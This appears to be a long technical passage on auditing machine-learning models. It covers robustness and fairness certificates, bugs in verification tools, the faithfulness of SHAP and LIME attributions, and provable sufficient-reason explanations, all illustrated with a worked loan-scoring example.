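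With σ = 0.2, the lender's model approves about 92% of noisy copies of A's application. Since Φ⁻¹(0.92) is about 1.41, the radius is about 0.28. This is close to A's true ℓ2 limit, because the lender's boundary is flat near A.

An auditor has to estimate p by sampling. If the model approves 9,200 of 10,000 noisy copies, the auditor can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.91, which gives a radius of about 0.27. Even if the model approved all 10,000, the radius at this confidence would be only about 0.64. Björklund and colleagues classify the result as a probabilistic certification. In this example, there is up to a 0.1% chance that sampling error made the radius too large.

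The certificate covers the smoothed classifier, not the original model. Imagine again a lender that secretly declines everyone with an income between 0.73121 and 0.73122. Noise almost never lands in so narrow a band, so the vote and the certificate stay the same. Yet the original model refuses a person with an income of 0.731215 and A's other details, who is only 0.07 away from A. The certificate therefore applies to real decisions only if the lender uses the smoothed classifier to make them. For a borderline applicant, the smoothed classifier's majority vote may differ from the original model's answer.

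### The perturbation set decides the question

A small ball can represent reporting errors, but not a move to a listed postcode. If the lender's income figures are accurate to within 0.05 and its other records are correct, A's and B's certificates prove that errors in those figures did not change either decision.

To check for discrimination, an auditor can choose a set in which only a protected attribute, such as sex or ethnicity, varies. In *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*, Benussi and colleagues (2022) certify that the model's outputs differ by at most δ for any two people within ε of each other, under a similarity measure learnt from data. This guarantee is broader than a certificate for A alone because it covers every possible applicant.

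A limit on how much a model's output can change may still allow its decision to change. Suppose the lender's auditor counts people as similar when they differ only in postcode. A listed postcode lowers the score of someone with a debt of 1 by a full point, but the lender would refuse them either way. It lowers B's score by only 0.3, yet B loses the loan as a result. An auditor who cares about outcomes would also have to check whether decisions change.

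Other perturbation sets describe changes that could happen to a physical object. Björklund and colleagues study patches, where every pixel inside a square can take any colour while the rest of the image stays fixed. This covers any sticker or patch of glare that fits in the square. They also estimate the share of a set on which the model gives the required answer, which is more informative than a yes or no. However, the share depends on how likely each input is. B gets the loan for flag values from 0 up to 0.95, which is 95% of the range, but real applicants can only have a flag of 0 or 1, and B doesn't get the loan at 1. Their software can account for these unequal probabilities.

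Realistic sets of inputs can be hard to write down exactly. One set of test problems in the annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, concerns small movements of an indoor camera. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre as an example. The specification lists the range of values each pixel takes during the movement and lets each pixel vary independently within its range. This box includes every view the camera could have during the movement, along with many images that no camera position would produce. A proof for the box therefore also holds for the camera's real views, but a counterexample may be an image the camera could never produce.

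Another set of problems uses a neural network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits. Its certificates cover the images this network can generate, so they apply to real slanted handwriting only to the extent that the generated images resemble it.

### Questions that a certificate leaves open

Two models can have the same certificate at A for different reasons. A second lender might use the score 0.4 − 2x3, which depends only on postcode. It gives A a score of 0.4, and if every feature moves by up to e, A's lowest score is 0.4 − 2e. The first lender gives A the same score and certified radius, but there income and debt account for the whole fall. An auditor who wants to know which features matter would need further certificates in which only one feature or group of features changes at a time, or a different kind of evidence.

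Stability also doesn't show that a decision is right. A model that approves every loan applicant can be certified at every radius for all of them, including those who can't repay. Researchers who evaluate verifiers therefore report the share of test inputs that are both correctly classified and certified, but calculating that share requires true labels.

A model can receive a fairness certificate and still disadvantage a group through proxies, which are features that stand in for a protected attribute. Suppose the lender's file records ethnicity, and the formula ignores it. Changing that field alone never alters a score, so the certificate holds for every applicant. If most members of one ethnic group live in listed postcodes, the postcode penalty still applies to them. An auditor can catch this by letting postcode vary together with ethnicity, but only if they already suspect postcode. A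 similarity measure learnt from data may help by treating people as similar despite differences correlated with the protected attribute.

### Errors in verification software

A certifier's code can be unsound even when its method has been proven sound. Tobler and colleagues found three ways to make the Lipschitz-based certifier published with *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* certify decisions that are not robust.

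The most serious problem was a bug that appears when a model has very small weights. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier of handwritten digits, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. These changes barely affect the true Lipschitz constants, but the certifier computed far smaller ones. By its calculation, 98.42% of 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and robust at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. The team then found that 8,682 of the images certified as robust could be altered within that radius to receive a different label.

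A second bug made the certifier approve, at any radius, any input whose output numbers are all equal, which is the least robust case possible. Someone with access to the weights can search for such an input. The third problem was rounding, which made the computed Lipschitz constant 0 for models with extremely small weights. A constant of 0 implies that no change to the input can affect the output.

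A provider could choose a model's weights to exploit the first bug, so an auditor cannot simply trust the provider's certifier. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks proofs that code meets its specification. Their certifier uses exact fractions to avoid rounding errors in the certificate, although some floating-point issues remain.

VNN-COMP results show how often different verification tools give incorrect answers. The organisers award 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for an incorrect one. In 2026 they counted one incorrect result for the winner, α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and 58 for nnenum. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had none, even though its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. The counts include missing or invalid counterexamples, so not every incorrect result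 is a false proof.

These counts may miss some false proofs. The organisers usually do not know the correct answer in advance, so they detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Some of the test problems therefore have known answers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes one set in which every problem has a counterexample that is hard to find, so a tool that claims a proof probably has a bug.

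Rounding can cause problems even when the verifier is correct. Most proofs assume the network computes in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds at every step, so a score very close to zero can come out positive or negative depending on the software. For 2026 the organisers chose one reference program to check counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline results reproducible but doesn't settle which sign is correct.

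### The size of networks that verifiers can handle

The 186 standard claims about the aircraft networks of 2017 originally took from seconds to days each to verify, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per claim.

The 2025 competition ranked seven tools, and the 2026 competition ranked 13. The winner in both years was α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. In 2026 it settled about 94% of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 claims and refuting 1,182. The largest network in both years was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. In 2026 α,β-CROWN proved all 18 claims about VGG-16, which covered changes ranging from a single pixel to the whole image.

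The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Two small vision transformers in the same competition have fewer than 80,000 parameters each, but the winner proved only 123 of 200 claims about them within the limit of 100 seconds per claim. Transformers multiply and normalise values, and these operations are harder to enclose between straight lines than ReLU is. The benchmark's designers had also removed the claims that simple linear bounds could prove. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 claims, but these may not all be sound, since ACT gave 10 incorrect results on other problems. The designers had also removed most of the inputs with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may fail to expose unsound tools.

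Certified training builds a guaranteed limit on the worst case into the training objective. This makes networks somewhat less accurate but easier to verify. Even so, in another 2026 benchmark, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 claims about six image classifiers trained this way within the 1,000 seconds allowed for each claim.

### Certificates for language models

Text is harder to certify than images in one respect, because one word cannot be changed into another by small steps. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. In the worst case, a verifier that can only query the model would have to try practically all of them. The paper concludes that verification needs a structured set of inputs, such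 as those that follow a stated grammar. It also argues against forcing a low Lipschitz constant on a language model, since that would prevent the sharply focused attention that many tasks require.

Most certificates for text cover changes to embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words or sentences inside a model. One VNN-COMP benchmark covers two safety tasks: recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and handling medical queries. A language model turns each sentence into an embedding, and a small network with about 4,000 parameters classifies it. The designers generated reworded versions of each sentence and drew the smallest box that contains their embeddings. In 2026 the two leading tools settled all 1,080 claims about how the classifier behaves inside these boxes, proving 418 and finding counterexamples to 662. The proofs cover the small classifier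 but not the language model that produces the embeddings, and a new rewording may fall outside the box.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies verification to a complete language model, the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. It tries to prove that the model's top choice for the next token stays the same when its embedded input changes slightly. At a radius of 0.002, the method certified 20 of 50 samples. Replacing one word with another would normally move an embedding much further than that.

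The guarantee is also weaker than a full proof, because testing guided the choice of the safety multiplier that widens the method's computed limits. A multiplier of 1.5 certified 54% of the samples, but tests found some unsound certificates, and raising it to 2.0 left none in 450 test cases. That is good evidence for those cases, but it does not rule out an unsound certificate on the next prompt.

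## Whether attributions show what a decision depends on

Auditors often take a large attribution to mean that the decision depends on the feature, and a zero to mean that it does not. Whether they are right depends on the attribution's faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes the model. The lender's two applicants show that both inferences can be wrong, even when the attributions are computed exactly.

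| Evidence about postcode | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP value, baseline (0.5, 0.5, 1) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| SHAP value, baseline (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| LIME coefficient, narrow kernel | 0 | 0 |
| Lowest score when only the flag varies | 0.1 | −0.05 |
| Can the flag alone flip the decision? | No | Yes |

All three attributions for postcode are the same for A and B, so an auditor who looks only at them cannot tell which applicant would lose the loan by moving to a listed postcode.

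Inferring "the decision depends on postcode" from "postcode contributed 0.4" requires two assumptions. One is that changing the feature would remove its contribution from the score. But changing A's postcode to a listed one lowers the score by only 0.3. SHAP's 0.4 is the average of 0.3 and 0.5, and the 0.5 comes from orders in which debt still has its baseline value. An auditor who subtracts 0.4 from A's score gets 0 and predicts a refusal, but the model gives 0.1 and approves.

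The other assumption is that the loss is large enough to take the score across the threshold. Both applicants' scores fall by 0.3, but only B's crosses, because it started 0.25 above the threshold while A's started 0.4 above.

A zero attribution is even weaker evidence. Narrow-kernel LIME gives the flag zero because it tests only tiny changes, and the flag has no effect on either applicant until it passes 0.7. The second baseline gives zero because its flag value is the same as A's and B's. Neither zero rules out that B would be refused if its flag were 1.

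### The impossibility theorems

These failures extend beyond the lender's model. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove a limit on every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the score and the average baseline score, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. A method is linear if the attributions for a sum of models equal the sum of the attributions for each model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's gradients along a path from the baseline to the input.

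The proof also assumes a rich class of models. Whatever behaviour near the input the auditor asks about, the class must include a model that behaves that way there and compensates further out. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

Three invented lenders that look only at income show how the compensation works. The baseline incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

- The first lender's score is income minus 0.5.
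- The second lender's score is −0.3 for incomes below 0.5 and 0.3 for all others.
- The third lender's score is −0.2 for incomes below 0.6 and 1.1 minus income for all others.

Each score averages 0 over the baseline, and each lender gives 0.3 to an applicant with an income of 0.8. Any complete method must therefore give income an attribution of 0.3 in all three cases. Yet a slightly higher income would raise the first score, leave the second unchanged and lower the third. (A ReLU network can imitate the jumps with steep ramps.)

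Bilodeau and colleagues treat the auditor's task as a hypothesis test. Suppose the auditor must use the attribution to decide whether the score rises or falls with income near 0.8. If the auditor answers "rises" with probability p when the attribution is 0.3, the answer is right with probability p for the first lender and 1 − p for the third. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would if the auditor ignored the attribution and guessed. Under the general theorem, the worst-case chances of a correct answer under the two hypotheses also cannot add up to more than 1. Linearity extends the argument to several features, because a model can be a sum of one-feature parts. The result applies to describing local behaviour, finding features the model should not use, and recourse (finding a change that would earn a better decision).

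The theorem does not apply to several approaches. If the auditor knows that the model is linear, an attribution of 0.3 for an income 0.3 above average can only come from a slope of 1. Gradients are not complete, and they correctly describe the effect of very small changes, but they do not show what happens when the postcode flag switches from 0 to 1. The auditor can also query the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that once the auditor has defined the task, repeated model evaluations can do better than many complex attribution methods. For B, a single query with the flag set to 1 answers the question about postcode, which the SHAP calculation did not answer with eight scores.

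The theorem concerns the worst case over a class of models, so it doesn't estimate how often this kind of hidden compensation occurs in real models. Attributions may still do better than guessing on typical models, but an auditor who sees only a SHAP value has no guarantee that the model is typical.

### Can SHAP rank irrelevant features first?

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argued in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that fixing the mathematical problems with SHAP as a measure of importance adds complexity, such as a need for causal reasoning. Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva raised a more specific objection in *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), arguing that Shapley values can give more importance to features that are irrelevant to a prediction than to relevant ones. They count a feature as relevant if it belongs to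 at least one minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction.

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Its model has two features, each 0 or 1. The model outputs 1 whenever the first feature is 1. If the first feature is 0, the model outputs −1/2 when the second is 0 and 3/2 when the second is 1. For the input (1, 1), the first feature alone guarantees the output of 1, whatever the value of the second.

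SHAP with all four inputs as the baseline gives the opposite impression. The average output is 3/4. Fixing the first feature raises it to 1, a gain of 1/4. But if the second feature is already fixed, the average is 5/4, and fixing the first lowers it to 1, a loss of 1/4. These changes average to 0, so the first feature gets 0. The second feature adds 1/2 when it is fixed first and nothing when it is fixed second, so it gets 1/4.

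Shapley values can also rank irrelevant features above relevant ones in classifiers and in larger models. Huang and Marques-Silva's *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reports that this happened in 61.75% of the functions examined. On the xd6 dataset, most of the top-ranked features were irrelevant for 25.8% of inputs. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings can occur with arbitrarily many true-or-false features. Smoothness does not prevent them either. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva's *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a model with a Lipschitz constant whose SHAP values are misleading in the same way.

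The lender's model is another example. Income and debt are the only minimal set of features that guarantees A's approval, so postcode is irrelevant to that approval in this sense. Yet SHAP ranks postcode first when the baseline is (0.5, 0.5, 1).

### Replies and corrected versions

One reply is that SHAP explains a score relative to a baseline, rather than a decision. In the two-feature example, the values 0 and 1/4 correctly divide the gap between the output of 1 and the average of 3/4. This defends SHAP as a description of the score, but it also means that we can't use the attributions to infer what the decision depends on.

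Relevance also depends on the chosen domain, the set of values the other features may take. Postcode is irrelevant to A's approval if income and debt can each take any value from 0 to 1. It becomes relevant if they can differ from A's values by at most 0.05, because an unlisted postcode alone then guarantees the approval. An auditor who reports that a feature is irrelevant therefore has to state the domain, just as an auditor who reports SHAP values has to state the baseline.

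Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley formula and blame the value function. *The Explanation Game* (2025) likewise traces the flaws to that choice alone. One correction uses the decision as the payoff: 1 if it matches the applicant's actual decision and 0 if not. A second correction sets v(S) to 1 only if the features in S guarantee the decision over the whole domain. Both corrections distinguish A from B:

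| Values for income, debt and postcode | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP on the score, baseline (0.5, 0.5, 1) | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.15, 0.3, 0.4 |
| SHAP on the decision, same baseline | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 |
| Shapley values based on guarantees | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

When the payoff is the decision, postcode's attribution is twice as large for B as for A. But it is still a third for A, even though A's approval doesn't depend on postcode. In 2024, Létoffé and colleagues tested this correction on six small decision trees already known to cause problems. Ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one 43 times across 112 inputs, while the corrected version never did. They warn that the correction can still fail on other models.

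The version of SHAP based on guarantees gives zero to all the irrelevant features and no others. However, its values are never negative and always add up to 1, so they don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the score, or by how much. They can also be harder to compute. For some kinds of logical circuit, a fast algorithm computes ordinary SHAP values exactly, but computing these values is NP-hard.

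The tool nuSHAP approximates these values by sampling. For complex models, it checks each guarantee only on sampled inputs, so a set of features passes if none of those inputs contradicts it. In a 2026 overview, Létoffé and colleagues compare nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to the top few features. The average overlap was 0 on handwritten digits, 0.37 on census income data and 0.84 on the iris flower data. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation between the rankings, which is too strong for iris. Low overlap shows that the two tools measure different things, but not which is more faithful, since they use different definitions of importance.

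### Tests with known answers

Researchers can test faithfulness more directly by planting a fault in a model and checking whether the explanations reveal it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with shortcut features, which predict the label in the training data but should play no part in the decision. They trained a model to predict bone age from hand X-rays, after adding a hospital tag to every training image of a child before puberty. They ran similar experiments with knee X-rays and dog photographs, and with stripes or a blurred background in place of the tag.

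To confirm that a model had learnt the shortcut, they added it to images the model had assigned to other classes. They counted a model as faulty if this moved more than 85% of the images into the shortcut's class, and as normal if every shortcut moved fewer than 10%. They then compared explanation maps, which show how much each pixel contributed, using a similarity score on which 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high.

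The explanations did reveal the fault when the images contained the tag. For the faulty bone-age model, the explanations' similarity to a map highlighting only the tag was 0.65 to 0.67 for three gradient-based methods and 0.81 for a fourth, Guided Backprop. The methods performed poorly on the blurred background.

The maps also highlighted the tag for normal models that did not use it, so a highlighted tag is not enough to show that a model uses it. On the bone-age task, the normal models' maps still had a similarity of between 0.46 and 0.61 to the tag-only map. On dog photographs, the plain gradient map matched the tag more closely for the normal model (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71).

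An auditor who does not suspect a tag may examine only images without one, so the maps have no tag to highlight. On these images, the similarity between the faulty and normal bone-age models' maps was 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for Guided Backprop. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do not reveal an unknown shortcut. The lower figures mean that the maps differed, but an auditor rarely has a normal copy of the model for comparison, and the difference would not identify the tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare explanations from faulty and normal models, and argues that some methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts.

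Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Participants who did not know about the possible shortcuts gave the faulty model a median rating of 3 with the attribution method SmoothGrad and 4 without any explanation. Those who did know also gave it a median of 3 with SmoothGrad, and they gave the normal model a 4. Informed participants rejected the faulty model, with a median of 2, only with a method that tests whether a model responds to a concept the user names in advance.

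These experiments did not include LIME or SHAP. In another experiment, LIME revealed a planted shortcut to people who did not know about it. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using photographs in which every wolf stood in snow, then showed its predictions to 27 students. After the students saw LIME's explanations, the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The conditions favoured LIME because the snow was visible in the photographs and easy to recognise as a bad reason.

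Another kind of test uses models simple enough that the correct attributions are known. Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, used logistic regression and naive Bayes, whose log-odds are a sum of one term per feature. They compared LIME and SHAP attributions with these terms on 20 datasets. The results varied widely, and in some cases the rank correlation with the terms was small or negative.

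Part of the mismatch may come from how the true terms are defined. For logistic regression, each term is the feature's weight times its value. SHAP on a linear score gives the weight times the value's difference from the baseline average, so a feature with an average value gets zero regardless of its weight. The two definitions agree only if the average is zero. This may help explain why Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues found that how they preprocessed the data had a large effect, especially for logistic regression.

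### Disagreement between methods

Auditors who cannot check an attribution against a known answer may compare several methods. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation tools at work. Almost always, 22 of them used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They counted it as a disagreement when methods chose different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. They were not concerned about different numerical values, which 24 of them considered incomparable between methods.

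The team then ran LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods on four datasets. On a neural network trained on criminal-justice records with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. On news articles, most pairs agreed on the position of fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. But on photographs divided into larger regions, LIME and KernelSHAP had 95% of their top features in common. On single pixels, two of the gradient-based methods had a rank correlation of 0.001. The size of the regions or other units being ranked may therefore affect agreement as much as the choice of method.

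In a follow-up survey, Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners how they resolve such conflicts. In 86% of responses, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

LIME and SHAP can both be correct when they disagree, as when they give A's debt opposite signs. They can also agree and be wrong about the decision. Narrow-kernel LIME and SHAP with the second baseline both give B's postcode zero, although B would lose the loan if the postcode were a listed one. Agreement is even weaker evidence that the methods are right if the developer has trained the model to produce it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to do this that lets the developer control the amount of disagreement.

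Some disagreement about rankings may be unavoidable when features carry nearly the same information, as gross and net income do. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) claim to prove that no full ranking of such features can be both faithful and stable, and that ordering a pair of them amounts to a coin flip. They propose averaging SHAP values over an ensemble of models. The paper is a preprint by independent researchers, who checked their theorems in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs. This check guards against logical errors but cannot show that their definitions match what an auditor means by "faithful".

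### What attributions add to a certificate

Attributions can reveal differences between models that have the same certificate. The second lender, whose score is 0.4 − 2x3, gives A the same score and certified radius as the original lender. With the baseline (0.5, 0.5, 1), SHAP gives A's income, debt and postcode 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 for the original lender, but 0, 0 and 2 for the second. An auditor can see from these values that the second lender's score depends only on postcode.

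Attributions also give a size and a direction for each feature, in the units of the score. For A, narrow-kernel LIME shows that adding 0.01 to debt would lower the score by 0.01, and adding 0.01 to income would raise it by 0.01. A certificate at radius 0.1 guarantees the approval but does not show which changes would help or hurt A.

The sizes of the attributions can help an auditor decide what to test. A model with 30 features has 435 pairs of features and 4,060 triples, and running a verifier on each could take too long. An auditor could start with the features that have the largest attributions, query the model with those features changed, and then request a certificate for any feature that appears harmless. For the lender, the first baseline ranks postcode first, and a query with the flag set to 1 finds B's refusal. The second baseline would rank postcode last, so an auditor who uses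 attributions to choose tests should compute them against several baselines.

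## Sufficient reasons: explanations backed by a proof

A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values guarantee a decision, whatever values the other features take. For a model f, an input x and a domain D of allowed inputs, a set S of features is sufficient when

for every x′ in D that matches x on S: decision of f at x′ = decision of f at x

A set of features S is a sufficient reason for a prediction if, with S held fixed, no allowed change to the other features alters the prediction. This is a form of robustness, so a verifier that proves robustness can also prove that S is sufficient.

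All the features together are always sufficient, so researchers look for smaller sets. A sufficient reason is minimal if dropping any one of its features breaks the guarantee. It is a smallest reason if no other sufficient reason has fewer features. Every smallest reason is minimal, but a minimal reason can have more features than a smallest one.

### Freeing one feature at a time

The basic method for finding a minimal reason is the deletion algorithm:

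1. Fix every feature at its actual value.
2. Free one feature, so that it can take any value in the domain, and run a verifier.
3. If the verifier proves that the decision still holds, leave the feature free. Otherwise fix it again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each remaining feature.

For the lender's two applicants, with each feature free to range from 0 to 1, the checks give these results:

| Feature freed | A's lowest score | B's lowest score |
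|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Debt | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Postcode | 0.1 | −0.05 |

Either applicant would score −0.1 and lose the loan with no income or with a debt of 1, so the algorithm keeps income and debt fixed. A's score never falls below 0.1 when only the postcode varies, so A's sufficient reason is income and debt. B's score can fall to −0.05, so B's sufficient reason needs all three features. A has no other minimal sufficient reason, because any set that leaves out income or debt allows a refusal.

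One pass through the features is enough. If freeing income allows a refusal, freeing other features as well still allows that refusal, so the algorithm never needs to check income again. A model with 30 features takes 30 runs of the verifier.

However, the algorithm has to free features cumulatively, because two features can each leave the decision unchanged when freed alone but change it when freed together (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026, in *FAME*). For example, Applicant A stays approved with small errors in every feature or after a move to a listed postcode, but not with both.

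### Adversarial examples and relevance

An adversarial example is a slightly changed input that gets a different decision. A counterfactual explanation also uses a changed input, to tell someone what would have had to be different for the decision to change. In both cases, the changed features form a contrastive reason, a set of features that can change the decision when altered.

Every sufficient reason must contain at least one feature from every contrastive reason. If it contained none of the features in some contrastive reason, all of those features would be free to change, and changing them could alter the decision that the sufficient reason guarantees. Conversely, any set that contains at least one feature from every contrastive reason is sufficient. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva related explanations to adversarial examples through a duality of this kind in 2019.

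For A, changing either income or debt alone can cause a refusal, so a sufficient reason must contain both. For B, changing income, debt or postcode alone can cause a refusal, so a sufficient reason must contain all three.

A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason. The deletion algorithm finds only one such reason, so a feature missing from its result could still be in another. The duality also helps here, because a feature is in some minimal sufficient reason exactly when it is in some minimal contrastive reason. Changing postcode alone cannot reverse A's approval, and any larger set that includes postcode also includes income or debt, either of which can reverse it alone. No minimal contrastive reason therefore includes postcode, so it is irrelevant to A's approval over the whole domain, even though SHAP can rank it first.

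### Limiting how far the free features can move

A distance-restricted sufficient reason lets each free feature move at most ε from its actual value. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) consider this restriction necessary for meaningful explanations of complex models such as neural networks.

The reason for the same decision changes with ε. If A's features can each move by up to 0.1, the reason is the empty set, because the approval is robust to all such changes. If they can each move by up to 0.3, income alone is a sufficient reason, and so is debt alone. If they can take any value in the domain, the reason must include both.

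### Several reasons for one decision

When a decision has more than one minimal reason, the order in which the algorithm frees features determines which one an auditor sees. Suppose A's postcode flag can take any value, while income and debt can each move by up to 0.15. If the algorithm frees postcode first, it must then keep income and debt fixed, and it reports those two. If it frees income and debt first, it reports postcode alone. Both reasons are minimal, but only the second has the fewest features possible.

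A provider who wanted to keep postcode out of the explanation could free it first. The proof would still be valid, so an auditor who only checked the proof would notice nothing wrong. To guard against this, the auditor could choose the order in which features are freed, or ask whether postcode is relevant, meaning that it appears in at least one minimal reason.

An auditor can also report the features that appear in every sufficient reason. These are the features that can each change the decision alone, and finding them takes one verifier run per feature. For A over the whole domain, they are income and debt. With the limits of 0.15, no feature can reverse the approval alone, so no feature appears in every reason.

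### Why the smallest reason is hard to find

An auditor who checked every set of features to find a smallest reason would need over a billion verifier runs for a model with 30 features. An algorithm can shorten the search by using contrastive reasons. It collects the changed inputs it has found and proposes the smallest set of features that includes at least one changed feature from each. If the verifier proves that this set is sufficient, it is a smallest reason. If not, the verifier returns another changed input to add to the collection.

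For A, the algorithm starts with the empty set, and the verifier might return an application with no income. The algorithm then proposes income alone, and the verifier might return an application with a debt of 1. The third proposal, income and debt, passes. In the worst case, the number of rounds still grows exponentially with the number of features.

Deciding whether there is a sufficient reason with at most k features means deciding whether there exists a set of at most k features such that, for all values of the other features, the decision holds. Problems of this "exists, for all" form make up the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for general neural networks. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can therefore always solve it with a polynomial number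 of verifier runs, even though each run can settle an NP-hard problem.

### Additive models

Finding a smallest reason is much easier for a neural additive model, which gives each feature its own small network and adds up their outputs. Each feature's effect is independent of the others, so the largest possible drops in the score add up. Suppose an approved applicant scores 0.4 above the cutoff, and the model's four features can lower the score by at most 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Letting the first two vary lowers the score by at most 0.3, so the approval stands. Letting any third feature vary as well would allow a drop of 0.6 or more, which could reverse it. The smallest reason is therefore the two features with possible drops of 0.3 and 0.5.

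*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) turns this into an algorithm. The algorithm runs a verifier on each small network to bound the largest fall its feature can cause, and narrows these bounds until it can rank the features. It then finds the cut-off by binary search, so the number of runs on the full model grows only logarithmically with the number of features.

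On breast cancer data, the smallest reasons averaged 4.0 features and took the new method 36 seconds each, while the deletion algorithm found reasons with over 16 features in more than 10 minutes. On the CREDIT dataset, the new method averaged 3.8 features in 133 seconds. The deletion algorithm found reasons of about the same size, 3.8 features, when it freed the least sensitive features first, but it took 408 seconds. On FICO's home-equity loan data, the new method's reasons averaged 5.6 features, against 9.5 and 15.6 for two deletion orders, but it took 318 seconds, against 250 and 146.

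The lender's model is not additive in this sense, because debt and postcode share a node. Refaeli and colleagues prove that allowing interactions among even a small, fixed number of features makes the problem Σ₂ᵖ-hard again. They offer two ways around this.

One option is to require that the interactions form small separate groups. The algorithm can then treat each group as a unit and still find a true smallest reason. On the German credit data, Refaeli and colleagues found reasons that contained 31% of the features on average, in under 4 minutes. The deletion algorithm's reasons contained 55% or 66%, depending on the order in which it tried the features, and took 27 or 51 minutes.

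The other is to use a stricter test than ordinary sufficiency, in which a free feature can take a different value in each part of the model where it appears. The lender's debt, for instance, could be 0.2 in one node and 0.9 in the other. Such impossible cases, which also make interval bounds too wide, can cause the method to reject a set that is sufficient. Any set that passes is a valid reason, but it may not be a smallest one in the ordinary sense. On criminal-justice records from the COMPAS dataset, these reasons contained 51% of the features, compared with 40% for the deletion algorithm with its better order.

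### Run times on general neural networks

For networks without additive structure, most systems look for a minimal reason instead of a smallest one. VeriX (Wu et al., 2023) uses a neural-network verifier to run the deletion algorithm on images. Its successor, VeriX+, checks pixels in batches and splits a batch in half when its check fails.

FaVeX, built by De Palma and colleagues, also starts with batches, but switches to single pixels once the batches stop helping. It reuses the case splits from earlier verifier runs and begins each search for an input that changes the decision from the input that came closest in the previous search. On traffic-sign images and a network with 20 ReLU nodes, FaVeX took 26 seconds on average, compared with 345 seconds for batches alone and 518 seconds for one pixel at a time.

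The order in which a method tests the pixels also affects the size of the reason. For the same traffic signs and network, the reason contained an average of 737 pixels with VeriX's order and 352 with FaVeX's.

On larger networks the verifier often runs out of time. The deletion algorithm then keeps the pixel fixed, so the reason remains sufficient but may no longer be minimal. On a network with about 230,000 ReLU nodes, De Palma and colleagues limited each check to 60 seconds and spent about 4 hours per handwritten digit. They did not find a changed decision for any pixel. The reasons contained 452 of the 784 pixels on average, and it was unclear which of these the decision needed.

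Their remedy is a verifier-optimal reason, which sorts the features into three groups:

- Invariants are features that the verifier proves can all vary together.
- Counterfactual features are those for which it finds a changed decision.
- Unknown features are those for which it runs out of time.

The counterfactual and unknown features make up the reason. The algorithm leaves unknown features free during later checks, which enlarges the perturbation set and makes changed decisions easier to find. If the verifier settles every check, no feature is unknown and the result is an ordinary minimal reason.

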